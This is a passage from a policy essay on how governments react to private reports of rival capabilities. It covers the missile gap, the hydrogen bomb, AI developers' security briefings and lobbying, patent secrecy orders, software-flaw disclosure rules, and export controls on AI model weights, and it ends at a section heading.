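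Secret advice had already persuaded Eisenhower to speed up work on missiles. A panel under James Killian, the president of MIT, recommended this in early 1955, and that September Eisenhower gave the ICBM the highest national priority, two years before the Soviet test. Goodpaster's account suggests that he treated satellites differently because he did not consider a satellite a threat in itself, and cared about Sputnik mainly for what it revealed about Soviet missiles. By the same reasoning, a confidential report about an AI model's hacking ability should be more likely to start a crash programme than one about its skill at mathematics.

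Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile gap as a race with private information and Sputnik as one with public information, but the two cases overlap. Sputnik's launch raised the secret missile estimates, and leaks brought those estimates into public debate.

### The hydrogen bomb

In early September 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Officials kept the news secret for about three weeks, until President Truman announced it on 23 September. At the end of October, the advisory committee under Oppenheimer still opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of the bomb, such as the physicist Edward Teller, warned that the Soviet Union might build one first.

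The argument became public in November, when a senator mentioned the new bomb on television and newspapers took up the subject. In late January 1950 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. On 31 January Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. According to a well-known account of his last meeting with his advisers, he asked whether the Soviets could build one, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

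The United States was still ahead when Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, but its lead had shrunk sooner than it expected, and officials feared falling behind later. Soviet scientists had begun research on a hydrogen bomb before Truman announced his decision, so American restraint might not have stopped them. Truman also didn't need a confidential report from his own scientists to learn of Soviet progress, since the decisive news came from a Soviet atomic test that US intelligence detected.

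### A national AI project

American proposals for a national AI project also rest more on fear of losing a lead than on evidence of a lag. A congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme in 2024, when American models were ahead. Aschenbrenner also thought the United States was ahead, and he expected the government to take charge of developing superintelligence within a few years.

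*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a possible full-scale national project, in which the government would race to build advanced AI, bring other developers into the project and try to gain unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and would prefer an international halt. They think a national project would make misuse by terrorists and others less likely, because fewer people would have access to the most capable models. But they rate its risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high.

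They also list how to measure the American lead as an unanswered research question. A government could therefore commit to a national project before it could reliably tell whether it was behind. Reports from its own developers would cover only domestic capabilities, and developers have commercial reasons to stress Chinese progress.

The United States has so far taken more limited steps. In November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission and directed the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for AI research. The order compared the effort's urgency with that of the Manhattan Project, but it relied on partnerships with private companies and did not take any of them over. The executive order and memorandum of June 2026 made the government a tester of frontier models and a bigger customer for them. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and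 Google still had no state owner.

The government has gone further with chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for the chip industry, largely because American companies depended on factories in Taiwan and South Korea for the most advanced chips. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of Intel, mostly in return for grants the company was already due to receive. Intel had fallen behind the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so here a lag led first to subsidies and then to partial state ownership. Anyone could see the lag in the companies' products, and Congress passed the act more than a year before the first American duty to report on frontier models.

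The Chinese company DeepSeek caused a public shock in January 2025 when it released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled leading American ones at a much lower price. American technology shares fell sharply on 27 January, and many commentators called the release a Sputnik moment. By then the government had already made its main commitments, and DeepSeek's success gave officials a new argument for them. OpenAI and its partners had joined Trump on 21 January to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion of private money on data centres, and Trump had signed the order on AI dominance two days later.

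An influence from confidential reports is harder to rule out in 2026. Officials saw unreleased models in the months before the June order and memorandum, and the order deals with the same kind of cyber capability those models had. The briefings could well have led to more testing and wider military use, but they did not lead to nationalisation. Because they described American strength, they are poor evidence of how Washington would react to a confidential report that it was behind.

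### Chinese support for AI and chips

China's best-known AI plan followed a public demonstration. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. A plan of that size takes longer than two months to write, so the match against Lee is more likely to have influenced it.

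China's state support for chips began before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo can't explain it. China set up a national semiconductor fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and in 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan intended to reduce reliance on foreign technology. A third round of the chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024. By then ChatGPT had been released, and the American export controls of October 2022 had cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. Both gave China reasons to spend more, but the controls were a more direct reason to spend on chips, and the restrictions of 2026 strengthened that reason.

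The early programmes cannot have been responses to American capability reports, because the United States had no such reporting until late 2023. Chinese spies might have learned something from later reports, but public releases and export controls are enough to explain the publicly visible spending.

### Whether the programmes would have happened anyway

Sceptics can point out that nearly all of these programmes began before the event that supposedly caused them. Eisenhower had made the ICBM a priority before Sputnik and the missile gap. American scientists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since the Second World War, and China was subsidising chips before AlphaGo's victories. On this view, governments in a long rivalry always have expensive projects waiting, and news of a lag only helps the projects' supporters win the argument for them.

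But winning the argument can change when a programme starts and how large it becomes. If a government would have spent $10 billion on an AI project in 2030 and a report leads it to spend $30 billion in 2028, the report has affected the race even though the project was coming anyway. A programme's early start also doesn't rule out the influence of confidential advice, because the advice may have come earlier too. Killian's secret report, for example, helped to make the ICBM urgent in the first place.

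Budget drafts could help to settle whether information or momentum drove the spending. For the missile gap, historians could compare the Air Force's requests, the White House's changes and the final budgets just before and after each new estimate. If the requests rose only after the estimates did, information probably mattered. If the Air Force had already asked for the same missiles and then cited the estimate to justify them, momentum is the better explanation.

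For AI, the most useful records would be the dates and attendance lists of developers' briefings, and drafts of spending plans from before and after them. Researchers could also compare agencies that received a report with similar agencies that did not. In China, they could compare AI with fields such as biotechnology, where no foreign breakthrough drew similar attention at the time. If state funding grew just as fast in those fields, general industrial policy would explain the AI spending better than alarm about a lag would.

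Much of this evidence may not be released for a long time. Naftali's account of how Khrushchev reacted to the American announcement in 1961 relies on records that Russia released only about 40 years later.

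## How developers use security briefings to seek favourable policy

Developers that brief officials about their models also want things from government, including contracts, electricity and protection from state laws. What they tell officials in private may therefore depend partly on what they hope to get.

A briefing can combine a finding, a prediction and a request. Suppose a developer shows officials that its new model can break into a hospital's network. Officials can check this finding by running the model. The developer then predicts that a Chinese company will have a similar model within six months. To check this, officials need intelligence about China, which the developer may lack too. Finally, the developer asks for faster permits for its data centres. The finding does little to support this request, since money for repairing hospital software might do more good.

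### The 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project

The most serious reported case of a developer warning about a foreign threat without evidence dates from 2017. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, summarises the New Yorker's account. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. When officials pressed him for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof but never supplied it. Officials investigated and found no evidence of such a project, and one later called the claim "a sales pitch".

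This account became public nine years after the meetings. Altman may have believed what he said, since China published its national AI plan in the same year as the meetings and a rumour of something bigger would not have sounded absurd. But the New Yorker also described a proposal inside OpenAI to have countries such as China and Russia bid against each other for its technology, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent fear of China.

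The officials in this case had their own sources on China and asked for proof, and OpenAI raised its money from private investors instead. But the officials did not publish what they found, so anyone who heard the same story elsewhere, such as a member of Congress, had no way of knowing that intelligence officials had already checked it.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

Most private briefings leave no public text, so the best evidence of what developers want comes from their open letters. In a letter to the White House on 13 March 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs proposed that AI companies give the government "learnings and access" in return for relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year (Lehane, 2025). Companies that took part would also get protection from some liability, classified intelligence about threats and easier routes to government contracts.

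Intelligence that officials share with a company could make the company's later briefings harder to judge. If officials tell a company about a Chinese programme and the company then cites that programme to support a request, the officials may mistake their own information for independent confirmation.

Lehane based much of his case on DeepSeek. He wrote that its R1 model was at best on par with several American ones, a claim anyone could test. He also called the company "state-controlled", but his main support was that Chinese law could force it to hand over data or manipulate its models. By that standard, almost any Chinese company is state-controlled. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before it was widely known. DeepSeek could strengthen the case for those policies, but it wasn't the original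 reason for them.

Lehane also wrote that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". That description helps a company seeking government support, because a wide lead would make help seem unnecessary and a lost one would make the company look like a poor investment. The description may still have been accurate. Dan Wang later estimated the lead at six to nine months, which fits reasonably well.

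On 27 October Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House again, this time about an "electron gap". China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States had added 51. He asked for a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year, along with wider tax credits, federal loans and faster permits. OpenAI and its partners were planning 10 gigawatts of data centres, so they stood to benefit directly.

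Both the figures and the objections to them are public. More than four-fifths of China's new generating capacity was wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their maximum output. Advanced chips were also scarcer than electricity for Chinese developers.

Both letters were meant for publication, so they can't show what OpenAI told officials in private. Nextgov/FCW's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025) comes a little closer because its reporters obtained comments OpenAI had sent to a group of legislators. The comments also linked energy policy to outpacing China. Other companies had similar aims. Just Security found that the submissions for the AI Action Plan, including those from Anthropic and Google, converged on energy, export controls and federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws.

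### OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI has changed its position on regulation more than once. In 2023 Altman asked Congress for an agency to license powerful models. By May 2025 he was testifying at a Senate hearing about winning the global AI race (Fortune, 2025). In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June, OpenAI moved part of the way back towards supporting regulation.

| Subject | March 2025 letter | June 2026 blueprint |
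|---|---|---|
| Federal testing | Voluntary | Mandatory before release for the most capable models, once CAISI has the capacity |
| State laws | Relief for companies that take part | Pre-emption of laws on the same frontier risks |
| Liability | Protection for companies that take part | No blanket protection |
| Export controls | Keep China out, but remove limits on computing power for allies | Strengthen controls and close loopholes |

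Some of these changes would burden OpenAI by requiring it to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them, pay for annual audits and protect whistleblowers. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release without penalty.

In a critique of OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that uses the same title, Khan (2026) argues that the testing requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She would prefer to give CAISI a limited extension when it is overloaded. She also warns that Congress might override state laws years before federal standards are ready to replace them.

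Khan's most important objection is to the companies' role in measurement. The blueprint gives priority to tracking recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is no agreed way to measure this, so CAISI would develop one with the companies and rely partly on their data. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. A company with that influence could affect what officials believe about the race without saying anything false in a briefing. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

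OpenAI also uses national security to argue against state regulation. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, writes that states should not have to manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. This is reasonable, because state officials generally lack the necessary clearances and secure computers. But it also means a company can reduce what states regulate by describing more of AI safety as national security.

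### Briefings that brought restrictions

Developers sometimes give warnings that invite regulation, which suggests that they do not brief officials only to win favours. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, and strictly limited its release. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) reports that the administration's work on AI security accelerated after this warning. By August both Anthropic and OpenAI were unhappy with what they saw as inconsistent government reviews. The June export controls on Anthropic's models had also followed a company's warning.

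A warning can still have commercial benefits. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release widely also advertises the model's capabilities, and the NSA began using Mythos. But Anthropic could not count on those benefits outweighing the restrictions, so its warning is better evidence of sincerity than one that carried no commercial risk.

Developers also disagree about policy. According to Khan, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint. Under the proposal, the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed the tests. Such rules could help a large company by keeping out smaller ones that can't afford to comply, but they would also let officials stop Anthropic's own products.

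The companies disagree less about China, and all of them would benefit if their Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Anthropic's submission to the White House in March 2025 asked for tighter chip controls and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Altman was less enthusiastic about export controls that year. He told CNBC that they probably weren't a reliable solution alone, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that export controls alone won't hold back China's AI ambitions*. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint nonetheless called for stronger controls. Officials who hear from several developers can therefore expect disagreement about testing, but less about whether to restrict chip sales to China.

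### Why secret claims are harder to challenge

When a company makes a claim in public, people with other interests or more knowledge can dispute it. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, and Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips to China, accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales". The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) disputed a broader claim, that the United States and China are in an escalating race to AGI, arguing that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first.

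China specialists without a security clearance can't respond to a classified claim, and may not know a company has made it. Competitors can't point out that the numbers are wrong, and an official with doubts can't send the slides to a university for a second opinion. If a company predicts in a secret briefing that China will catch up by next summer, and China doesn't, few people will be able to hold the company accountable.

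Officials may also need the company's help to understand what it shows them. Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, quote the retired general Jack Shanahan, who described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another expert told them, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." If so, a live demonstration may persuade officials more than a table of results, and the developer usually chooses what to demonstrate. Pruet and colleagues conclude that security planning depends on better information from AI laboratories. They are probably right, but relying on the laboratories for it makes officials more dependent on companies that want favourable policy from them.

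Secrecy also hides who has influenced a policy. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not say who had seen its testing framework. Two days later, Tucker (2026) wrote in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, an article on secret safety measures, that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts.

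In closed meetings, intelligence officers can use secret evidence to question a company's claims, as they apparently did in 2017, and the company may admit weaknesses that it would hide from customers. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the officials lack expertise or want the claims to be true.

### What independent testing can correct

If a developer exaggerates what its model can do, CAISI or the NSA can find out by running it. They are less likely to catch a developer that understates a model's abilities, because testers may not find the prompts or tools that bring out its best performance. They also can't test a model that the developer never mentions.

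Government testers can check some claims about foreign progress too. In September 2025 CAISI published tests that found DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones, but it could test only models that DeepSeek had released. Intelligence agencies would have to check a developer's claim that China secretly has something better. Tests also can't show whether tax credits or pre-emption would be a sensible response.

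CAISI is also currently a weak check. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre has no permanent leader. In the autumn the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that three senior officials were due to move there.

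OpenAI has asked for more funding for the centre, which a company hoping to avoid scrutiny would probably not do. But the centre depends on developers' consent, so it has a reason not to antagonise them. The NSA has far more money than the centre and its own intelligence on China. It also wants the models for itself and, like the Air Force during the missile gap, may benefit if a foreign threat appears larger.

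### How often a briefing has changed policy

Anthropic's warning about Mythos is the only fairly good case in the public record of a developer's warning changing policy. Officials could also see that the company had restricted the model, so it is hard to say how much the private part of the warning mattered. The warning also concerned Anthropic's own model, not a foreign one.

The other cases are weaker. OpenAI seems to have gained nothing from the 2017 claim. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 included several things OpenAI had requested in March, such as faster data centre construction, but many others had publicly asked for the same things, and Trump had made AI dominance official policy in January. Several large companies supported pre-emption, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A year later, Lehane still described a national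 framework as something the country lacked.

No public evidence shows that a developer's private claim about Chinese progress led the government to adopt a policy it would otherwise not have. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because failed claims are probably more likely to become public than successful ones. Officials may eventually tell a journalist about a claim they recognised as a sales pitch, but they have no reason to report one they believed.

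## Secrecy orders and other state claims on privately reported discoveries

A government that learns of a private discovery may want to stop the discoverer from telling anyone else, and may also want to use the discovery. Secrecy could keep a capability from rivals for longer, but official use could give them a reason to catch up. Governments have tried both with nuclear physics, encryption and software flaws, mostly under laws older than modern AI.

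### The Invention Secrecy Act

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in return for publishing how the invention works. In 1917 Congress let the Patent Office hold back inventions that might help an enemy in wartime, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended this power into peacetime. The act authorises secrecy orders, which forbid an inventor to publish or disclose an invention. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* contains most of the procedure:

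1. The inventor applies for a patent, describing the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it. For the next six months, the inventor needs a licence to apply abroad.
2. Patent Office staff with security clearances compare the application with a classified list of sensitive technologies, and show possible matches to the defence agencies concerned.
3. If an agency's head thinks that publication would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue an order. It can't overrule the agency.
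4. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it any number of times.
5. An inventor who knowingly breaks the order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and may lose the application and any claim to compensation.
6. Once the Patent Office finds the invention patentable, the inventor can ask the agency for compensation. If they can't agree on a settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more.

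The U.S. Code also suspends yearly renewal during a war or a declared national emergency. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, and its legal effects kept some orders in force without review until March 1979.

Few patent applications result in a secrecy order. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the Patent Office received 107,409 applications in fiscal year 1979, showed 4,829 to defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of the applications placed under orders, 200 already carried security markings when they arrived.

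Inventors who did receive an order had little chance of compensation. The armed services had requested more than 41,000 orders in 40 years, but the Defense Department had received only 29 compensation claims since 1945 and had denied ten of them. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Inventors will struggle to prove that buyers would have bought an invention they weren't allowed to see.

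The latest official count is 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
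| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

Hansen, a patent attorney, gives a newer but unofficial figure of 6,543 in *Your patent sucks* (2026), with 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal year 2025. The sharp rise in new orders since 2020 therefore doesn't show that the government is seizing more private ideas. In 2024 the Navy requested 168 of the 356 new orders and the NSA only two. Another 145 were of the mildest type, which allows wide use of the technical data while preventing unlawful exports (USPTO, *Secrecy and License to Export*, 2026).

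### British patents and American atomic secrets

Section 22 of Britain's Patents Act 1977 lets the patent office ban publication of an application if publishing it might harm national security or public safety. A minister must review the ban at least once a year and can choose whether to compensate an inventor who suffers hardship.

Britain is more open than the United States about which inventions are at risk of a secrecy order. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, compares a 2008 British list of sensitive technologies, which officials released with few deletions, with a 2009 American list that is blacked out except for broad headings such as "Vehicles". The last full American list to become public dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical weapons. An inventor under the mildest American order can still apply for a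 patent in Britain, so allies can share a secret without publishing it.

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is "restricted data", classified from the moment somebody creates it, whether or not they apply for a patent. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* notes that the rule applies even to a student who works out such information alone.

The government tested this power in 1979, when it won a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. About six months later, a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule violates the right to free speech.

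### Szilard's patent

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, realised that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, the process could repeat and release enormous energy. He applied for patents on this chain reaction in 1934, without knowing which element would sustain it. He feared what Germany might do with the idea, so he wanted a government to keep it secret. British law allowed this if the inventor assigned the patent to a military department.

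The War Office replied in 1935 that it saw no reason for secrecy. The physicist Frederick Lindemann then wrote to the Admiralty on Szilard's behalf. He argued that secrecy was worthwhile even if the odds against the invention were a hundred to one, because secrecy would cost the government nothing. The Admiralty accepted the patent in early 1936, and the patent stayed secret until 1949.

Keeping the patent secret doesn't seem to have slowed anyone. In early 1939 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, published evidence that uranium atoms split. Szilard asked other physicists not to publish follow-up work, but Joliot-Curie's group in Paris reported that each split releases several neutrons, and German scientists alerted their government that April. The patent didn't lead to a British weapons programme either. That began in 1940, after two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and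 Rudolf Peierls, privately told officials that a bomb would need far less uranium than experts had assumed. The government could act on their estimate, whereas Szilard had offered a principle with no known material to make it work.

Szilard may have done more to slow Germany by keeping one measurement unpublished. In 1940 he persuaded Enrico Fermi, his colleague at Columbia University, not to publish results showing that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. No government had ordered Fermi to withhold them. The German physicist Walther Bothe got a misleading result from impure graphite, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, partly because some Germans suspected that impurities had affected Bothe's result.

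### The 1978 encryption orders

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented a device that used encryption to protect computers from intruders. The university's research foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. The order didn't explain the danger or how to appeal. It required him to name the people he had sent his work to, but his department may have mailed his technical report to anyone who asked for it.

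Around the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios that Carl Nicolai and others had invented. Time reported that the agency had offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and that they had refused both.

The NSA was divided over a secrecy order for the scrambler, according to the agency's own account, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The agency's research engineers and the staff who protected American communications opposed an order, and one senior official pointed out that the underlying techniques were already public. The operations directorate wanted one, and the director, Admiral Bobby Inman, decided to "err on the side of national security".

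Both orders drew protests and wide press coverage, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Davida's chancellor wrote to the National Science Foundation, which had funded the work, and Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Inman later blamed the first order on a mistake by middle management. He also complained that the second had advertised the invention, since buyers could assume anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be good. Foreign governments could have drawn the same conclusion.

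The NSA then looked for other ways to influence cryptographers. Inman wanted powers over their research like those in the Atomic Energy Act, but Congress never granted them. In 1980 he tried to take over funding for part of a project by Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption. Adleman said he would refuse because he feared that the NSA might classify his results and cut off his funding if he objected. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials settled on voluntary review of papers before publication. The NSA had more success with cooperation than with censorship, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories.

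### Who gets to use a software flaw

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Researchers may not publish details until the maker has had a reasonable chance to release a fix, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a two-day reporting duty for network operators as still in force. According to Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place*, the duty also covers the Chinese subsidiaries of American companies, so the Chinese state can learn of a flaw found inside a foreign company before that company's customers do.

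Limiting early publication is common practice in cybersecurity, so the state's use of the reports matters more. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces how the reports pass from the industry ministry to other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China*, Cary said the state was "piggybacking" on the rewards companies pay researchers for finding flaws. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws.

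There is fairly strong evidence that intelligence officers have access to the reports. It is harder to prove that they used a particular report in an attack, because hackers may have found the same flaw themselves. The authorities do want to be told of flaws first. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and told its maker. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

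American companies have no general duty to give newly found flaws to intelligence agencies. When an American agency finds, buys or receives one that the maker doesn't know about, the government uses a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker. Under a charter published in 2017, representatives of agencies including the NSA, the CIA and the Commerce Department weigh how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it would be for spying. Every year they reconsider the flaws they have kept secret. But agreements with outside partners can exempt a flaw from disclosure, and the government doesn't publish how many it keeps secret. It has said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023.

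Software flaws that a government keeps secret can also help its rivals attack. For years the NSA exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows with a tool called EternalBlue, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. The NSA had warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March, but many computers still lacked it. North Korean hackers used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack in May, and Russian hackers used it in the NotPetya attack in June.

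A developer whose model finds many flaws can limit this danger by telling the software makers and the government at the same time. The NSA could then use a flaw only until users installed the fix. If the developer told only the NSA, officials would decide how long everyone else stayed vulnerable. The equities process would not settle what to do with the model itself, which could keep finding flaws after users had patched the first ones.

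### How far these powers reach into AI

Developers can keep a model's weights outside the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent on them. They normally protect weights as trade secrets, so the Patent Office has nothing to review. They do sometimes patent training methods, and a secrecy order on an application could stop them from publishing the method if they haven't already. Developers can avoid this risk by keeping the method to themselves or publishing it before they apply.

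Publishing before applying for a patent has become easier since the act was written. Under rules in force since 2013, an inventor can disclose an invention anywhere in the world and still apply for an American patent within a year. Nestor argues that this weakens secrecy orders, because agencies are unlikely to restrict something already public. Inman had said much the same about Davida, who would not have faced an order if he had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent.

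Mathematics found by AI is even harder to control. In a 1978 memorandum cited by the House Committee on Government Operations, the Justice Department doubted that a cryptographic algorithm could be patented. Courts have since accepted some patents on software, but not on mathematics itself. The Patent Office told the committee that an agency could request a secrecy order even if the subject matter was not patentable. A mathematician who applied for a patent on a code-breaking method could therefore receive an order and have little prospect of compensation. The act would not cover a mathematician who posted a proof online instead, or a company that kept its method private, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their 2026 cryptography findings.

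The rules on restricted data apply even without a patent, but they cover only nuclear matters. If a model could produce an accurate bomb design, officials might argue that its weights contained restricted data and that sharing them was a crime. They could not argue this about a model that was only good at hacking or AI research. Ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials can classify their own tests of a model but not a discovery that a company made independently.

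A company can give the government more control by agreement. Miles Foy, a Justice Department lawyer, told Congress in 1980 that the government could sometimes obtain a court order to enforce a secrecy agreement. He said it might have no remedy against someone who had made no such agreement if no statute applied and there was no extraordinary danger. Developers that join classified tests, accept defence contracts or let their staff obtain security clearances may therefore give the state a stronger claim over what they learn than patent law does. Export licensing, like these agreements, doesn't depend on a patent.

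The First Amendment also limits what Congress could add. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and said that courts must strongly presume any advance ban on speech to be unconstitutional. Nestor thinks the Invention Secrecy Act may be constitutional as a whole but unconstitutional in some cases, especially since the information comes from a private person. The Justice Department concluded in 1978, in an opinion quoted in Secure Messaging Apps, that export rules were unconstitutional where they required private cryptographers to get approval before sharing their ideas. A mathematical proof is clearly speech, but model weights are a harder case because people run them to do things and can't read them as an argument, and the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on them.

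Stronger state powers over reported discoveries might leave officials knowing less. The House committee complained that private inventors had to choose between publishing without protection and risking "Government confiscation of their ideas". Kolt and colleagues saw a risk that mandatory disclosure would lead AI developers to test less, and a similar threat of confiscation could give developers another reason to do so.

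### Slowing rivals or serving the state

The best evidence on secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office issued more than 11,000 of them. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but that they also held back its commercial use and later inventions that would have built on it. Even when an order hid a technology from the public, enemy scientists may have developed it themselves.

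States have sometimes used inventions they kept secret. In 1961 the American armed services paid International Telephone and Telegraph $1 million to settle past claims over a radar invention that had been under a secrecy order from 1941 to 1945. David Pelton Moore, who may have invented solid rocket propellant, gave the Navy a free sample for testing in 1948. The government classified the results and sent them to 43 laboratories and contractors, but not to him. A secrecy order in 1956 then ended his talks with private investors. He later sued the government for using his invention without permission, and was still waiting for a decision at 102.

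China's rule on software flaws probably serves the state most directly, because it supplies a steady flow of discoveries that intelligence officers can use at once. American secrecy orders do less of this, since most cover inventions that the government made or paid for and could use anyway. There is no good evidence that either system slows a rival for long. When a state gains from claiming a private discovery, it seems to do so mainly by using it first, which is also what rivals are most likely to fear.

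Secrecy protects a discovery only until somebody else makes it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out a form of encryption that lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ classified it. Four years later, Adleman and two colleagues found essentially the same method and published it. AI may shorten such periods. If Chinese models are six to nine months behind American ones, as Dan Wang estimates, they may soon be able to make any discovery that an American model made on its own. A training method could stay secret longer if it combined many small findings that a rival would have to make one by one.

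## How government knowledge of capabilities led to export controls on AI models

The first American export control on AI models was based on the computing used to train a model, not on what the model could do. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, the same threshold that had triggered reports under Executive Order 14110. The rule left out open-weight models because, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

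The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, and said it "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a rescission, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, developers no longer had to plan for export licences for model weights.

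Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model. Sending a copy from the United States to a laboratory in Seoul is an export. Giving one to a Korean engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is a deemed export, because American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Controls on weights don't affect ordinary users, who send questions to a model running on the developer's computers and never receive the weights. In June 2026, the US government restricted this remote use as well.

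### From the June order to the shutdown

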